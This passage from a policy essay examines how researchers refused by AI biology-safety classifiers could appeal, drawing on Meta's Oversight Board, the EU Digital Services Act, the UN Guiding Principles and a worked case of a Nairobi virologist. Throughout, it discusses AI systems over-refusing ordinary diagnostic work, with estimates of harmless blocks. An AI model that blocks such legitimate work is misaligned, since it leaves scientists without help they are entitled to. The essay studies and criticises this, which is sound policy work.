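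A researcher can also apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) aims to send applicants a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. Its general grounds for rejection include the legal environment in which an organisation works and the risk that somebody could compel access. An applicant who can correct a mistake about her employer still can't change her country's laws. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers approved organisations the company's mainline models for biology and reserves the right to end access "in its sole discretion". Neither programme's published terms include an appeal.

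### Numbers, notice and appeal

Social-media companies have dealt with similar complaints for longer. In 2018 a group of academics and campaigners published the Santa Clara Principles, which ask three things of a platform:

- **Numbers:** it should publish how many posts and accounts it removes, broken down by the rule they broke.
- **Notice:** it should tell each affected user which rule it applied and how it found the post.
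- **Appeal:** a person who had no part in the original decision should reconsider it, let the user add information, and explain the result.

An expanded version in 2021 also asked for moderators who understand the language and culture of the people they judge. Anthropic's ban figures only partly meet the request for numbers. Its "bio" label is a very short notice. Users whose questions the classifier blocks have no appeal of this kind.

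The 2018 principles suggested that independent outside review might become important in the long term. Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to provide such review. The Board's members include academics and journalists, and Meta funds it through a trust. Users must first finish Meta's own appeals process. The Board then selects a few cases it considers difficult and important to many other people. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board's rulings on those posts bind Meta but its policy recommendations do not.

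By the end of 2021 the Board had received more than a million appeals and decided 20 cases, 14 of them against Meta. That 70% does not measure how often Meta is wrong, because the Board looks for hard cases. Fewer than one appeal in 50,000 led to a decision, so the Board was almost useless to anyone who wanted an ordinary mistake corrected.

The Board has more influence through its recommendations, when Meta accepts them. Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by December 2025, though an answer can be a refusal. When Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with notes written by users in January 2025, the Board could only complain three months later that the company had acted "hastily", as Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* reported. Critics also object that the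 Board is not fully independent, because Meta funds it and sets its limits. The Board took up permanent account bans only in 2026, and then raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts.

An AI developer could use a similar board to settle a few cases that affect many people. If it ruled that a classifier should stop blocking hospital diagnosis, thousands of laboratories might benefit. But the board would be too slow for a scientist who needs an answer this week.

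### The European rules and the UN's criteria

The EU's Digital Services Act makes much of this compulsory. A service that hosts users' material must give a clear and specific reason when it removes a post or closes an account for breaking the rules. Larger platforms must also handle complaints free of charge, and may not leave the decision to software alone. A dissatisfied user can then go to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the platform must deal with the body in good faith.

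Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how this worked at one certified body between April 2025 and March 2026. The centre made about 10,300 decisions, mostly about Facebook and Instagram. In the 2,907 cases where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Users with suspended accounts fared worst. Their 5,000-plus eligible complaints led to fewer than 150 decisions on the merits, and the centre ruled against the platform in about a third of those.

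A default ruling does little for a user whose account stays closed, and the centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions. Users who bring disputes don't represent all users, so the 59% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. AI developers would have less opportunity to block a review in this way, because a refused user usually still has her question and can submit it herself.

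It is unclear how much of the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The new duties apply from January 2027 and cover the search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), but they may or may not extend to ordinary chat.

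Those duties concern risk assessment, audits and data for researchers. Users have a right to take disputes with online platforms to an outside body, but they have no such right against a search engine unless it is also a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse argue in *Between search and platform* (2026) that ChatGPT is both, which would give users a better claim. But treating a chatbot's answers as users' material could also let its maker escape liability for them, as The Next Web pointed out. Anthropic maintains in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Appeals Centre Europe takes no cases about either chatbot.

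European researchers may still get useful information from the Act, which lets vetted researchers request data to study large-scale risks, including risks to public health. A university might ask how often ChatGPT's search function refuses medical questions, though the Commission would have to accept that refusals pose such a risk.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply more widely, but no court enforces them. Under them, a complaints procedure should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and the company should learn from it. A procedure that a company runs itself should also be based on dialogue with the people it serves. A predictable procedure has known steps with a time frame for each, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's ban appeals have. An equitable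 one gives people the information and expert help they need to argue their case. According to the commentary, a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide its outcome alone, so an independent third party should make any ruling.

### Where refusals differ from removed posts

Appeals against refusals are harder to review than appeals against removed posts, because there is no answer to read or restore and the reviewer must judge what the model would have written. Delay also does more damage. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and the outbreak a laboratory was asking about could be over by then. Nobody but the user sees a private refusal, so journalists cannot collect examples unless users publish their conversations.

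A refusal notice that names a category but not the exact trigger gives attackers little help with rewording their questions. An attacker who read "Biology: work on a listed virus" would learn almost nothing new about his own question, while an honest virologist would learn that the virus caused the block and that a vetting programme might lift it.

People could handle the volume by reviewing some cases and sampling the rest. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day against bans in the first half of 2026, too many for a panel of scientists, but biology probably accounts for a small share of them. For blocked questions, a random sample of 400 from one country would usually estimate the share of harmless ones to within five percentage points. Sampling fifty countries would mean reading 20,000 conversations, which at ten minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two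 people. The developer would have to remove identifying details first, because these users never asked anyone to read their questions.

Reviewers also need to be specialists, because judging whether a question about a virus is routine takes more expertise than comparing a post with published rules, as a moderator does. Governments seldom give security clearances to foreigners, so a panel that required an American clearance would probably have no Kenyan members. Biology rarely requires a clearance, because most of it is public. Reviewers could sign confidentiality agreements and read the refused question without seeing the answer that an unrestricted model would give.

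The most serious objection is that attackers can ask for a review too. In the invented classifier example, after the 85% cut, the classifier blocked 15,000 harmless conversations and 95 malicious ones. If one in 20 of each asked for a review, reviewers would see 750 honest people and about five attackers. If attackers fooled the reviewers one time in ten, half an attacker would get through on average. On the earlier figures for harm, that would mean between 50 and 2,500 expected deaths, a very large harm to accept to spare 750 people some inconvenience.

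Asking for a name and an employer would deter many attackers, but reviewers should also consider how much the refused information would help a liar. For most diagnostic questions it would help very little, so the reviewer can release the answer without being certain that the person is honest. For a request to redesign a virus, the reviewer would need much better evidence about the person.

### A diagnostic test in Nairobi

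Suppose the virologist in Nairobi has a laboratory test for Rift Valley fever that misses some infected patients. She asks Fable to find the fault in her protocol. The classifier treats this as virology and passes the question to Opus 5, whose answer doesn't solve the problem. She first presses the thumbs-down button but gets no reply. She cannot use Anthropic's appeal form, because it is only for people whose accounts the company has banned.

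She then looks for vetted access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was admitting only US organisations in September, and IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described it as invite-only. OpenAI is more promising, since her institute can apply to its biology programme. The institute must meet governance conditions like those for GPT-Rosalind and agree to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over misuse of the access. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that administrative and financial obstacles kept small university laboratories from getting enterprise access. If OpenAI turns her institute down, she can ask support staff to review the decision, or try Kimi.

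Better vetting would solve part of her problem before she needed to appeal. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose four risk levels for AI tools trained on biological data. The checks on users depend on the tool's level and on whether they download the whole model or use it through an API, where the host can watch for misuse.

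| Risk level | Who may download the model | Who may use it through an API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The paper's examples of level 3 include a model that designs adeno-associated viruses able to evade existing immunity. The gene-therapy researcher in Brazil could use such a tool through an API after a check of her email address and employer. Even at level 4, the Nairobi virologist would only need to prove her identity, show some link to the scientific community, such as a publication, and explain why she wanted the tool, which she could probably do in an afternoon.

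The framework was written for specialised tools. A general model such as Fable can help with many more steps of an attack, so its developer may reasonably ask for more. Carter and Butchello also report that some interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions and count against researchers in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated check, to weigh the evidence. The paper recommends transparent and consistent criteria but does not describe how someone who fails them could appeal.

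### A procedure with deadlines

A procedure for the virologist could combine this kind of vetting with an independent review.

| Stage | What happens | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The developer names the subject it blocked, gives a reference number and discloses any government order behind the block | Immediately |
| Company review | Staff who did not build the classifier read the question and her explanation | 2 working days in an outbreak, otherwise 10 |
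| Outside review | Three scientists decide, at least one of them from a region where the disease circulates | 5 more working days in an outbreak, otherwise 20 |
| Error rates | Independent reviewers check a random sample of blocks, and the developer publishes the share of harmless ones for each country | Every six months |
| Renewal | The wide block lapses into the narrow one unless a majority of all the outside reviewers votes to extend it | Every six months |

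In Nairobi, the notice would identify the virus as the reason for the block. The virologist would press a button to request a review, attach her protocol and institutional details, and say that clinics were waiting for the test. A member of Anthropic's staff would have two working days to check her details and the question. If the company still refused, the case would go to a biosecurity specialist, an expert in diagnostics and a virologist from, say, Uganda or Senegal. They would have five working days to decide. None of them could belong to a laboratory competing with hers, because her protocol might be unpublished.

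If Anthropic missed its deadline, the case would go to the outside reviewers automatically. They could start with the question the refused person had supplied, so the company could not stall them by withholding its records. But a missed deadline alone should not release the answer, since a delay is no evidence that the request is safe.

The reviewers' decision should bind the developer, as the Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta. But the reviewers should have no power over the narrow rule against making a pathogen spread more easily, because a wrong reversal there could be catastrophic and almost no honest user would need one. A developer that objected to a ruling could show the reviewers new evidence about the applicant and ask them to reconsider. Otherwise it would have to answer the applicant's question and use the case to retrain the classifier, so that the next hospital didn't need to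 appeal.

National academies and public-health agencies could nominate the reviewers, and the developers could pay them through a common fund. Reviewers who serve several developers should judge each company's rule separately, so that a researcher refused by one company could still try another.

The outside reviewers should decide which blocked requests were harmless, because Anthropic's definition of a false positive would make Kenya's rate look excellent even if its virologists got no answers. If a country has too few blocked requests to sample, the reviewers should examine all of them. They should also combine the smallest countries' figures so that nobody can identify an individual laboratory.

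### Who writes the rule

The procedure would give the virologist a reason for the refusal, a deadline and a judge who doesn't work for Anthropic. Anthropic would also find it harder to maintain a broad block out of habit, since it would have to defend the block twice a year. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the procedure would improve accountability and transparency much more than consent.

Reviewing individual refusals would not help the researcher in Shanghai, because Anthropic excludes her before she can ask a question. Anthropic's regional rule would need a separate review, which could at least consider people who have left a barred country or whose employer's ownership is disputed. Outside reviewers also could not restore access that a government had ordered a company to cut off.

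The reviewers can veto how wide the block stays because they decide whether to renew it, but they would be voting on a rule that Anthropic had written. A virologist from Uganda may understand the Nairobi laboratory's needs well, but Kenyans did not choose her to speak for them. If Kenya's health ministry thought the block should never cover diagnosis, it could support one laboratory's appeal after another and hope that the reviewers agreed. To settle the matter in advance, it would need to take part when Anthropic decides what the classifier should cover.
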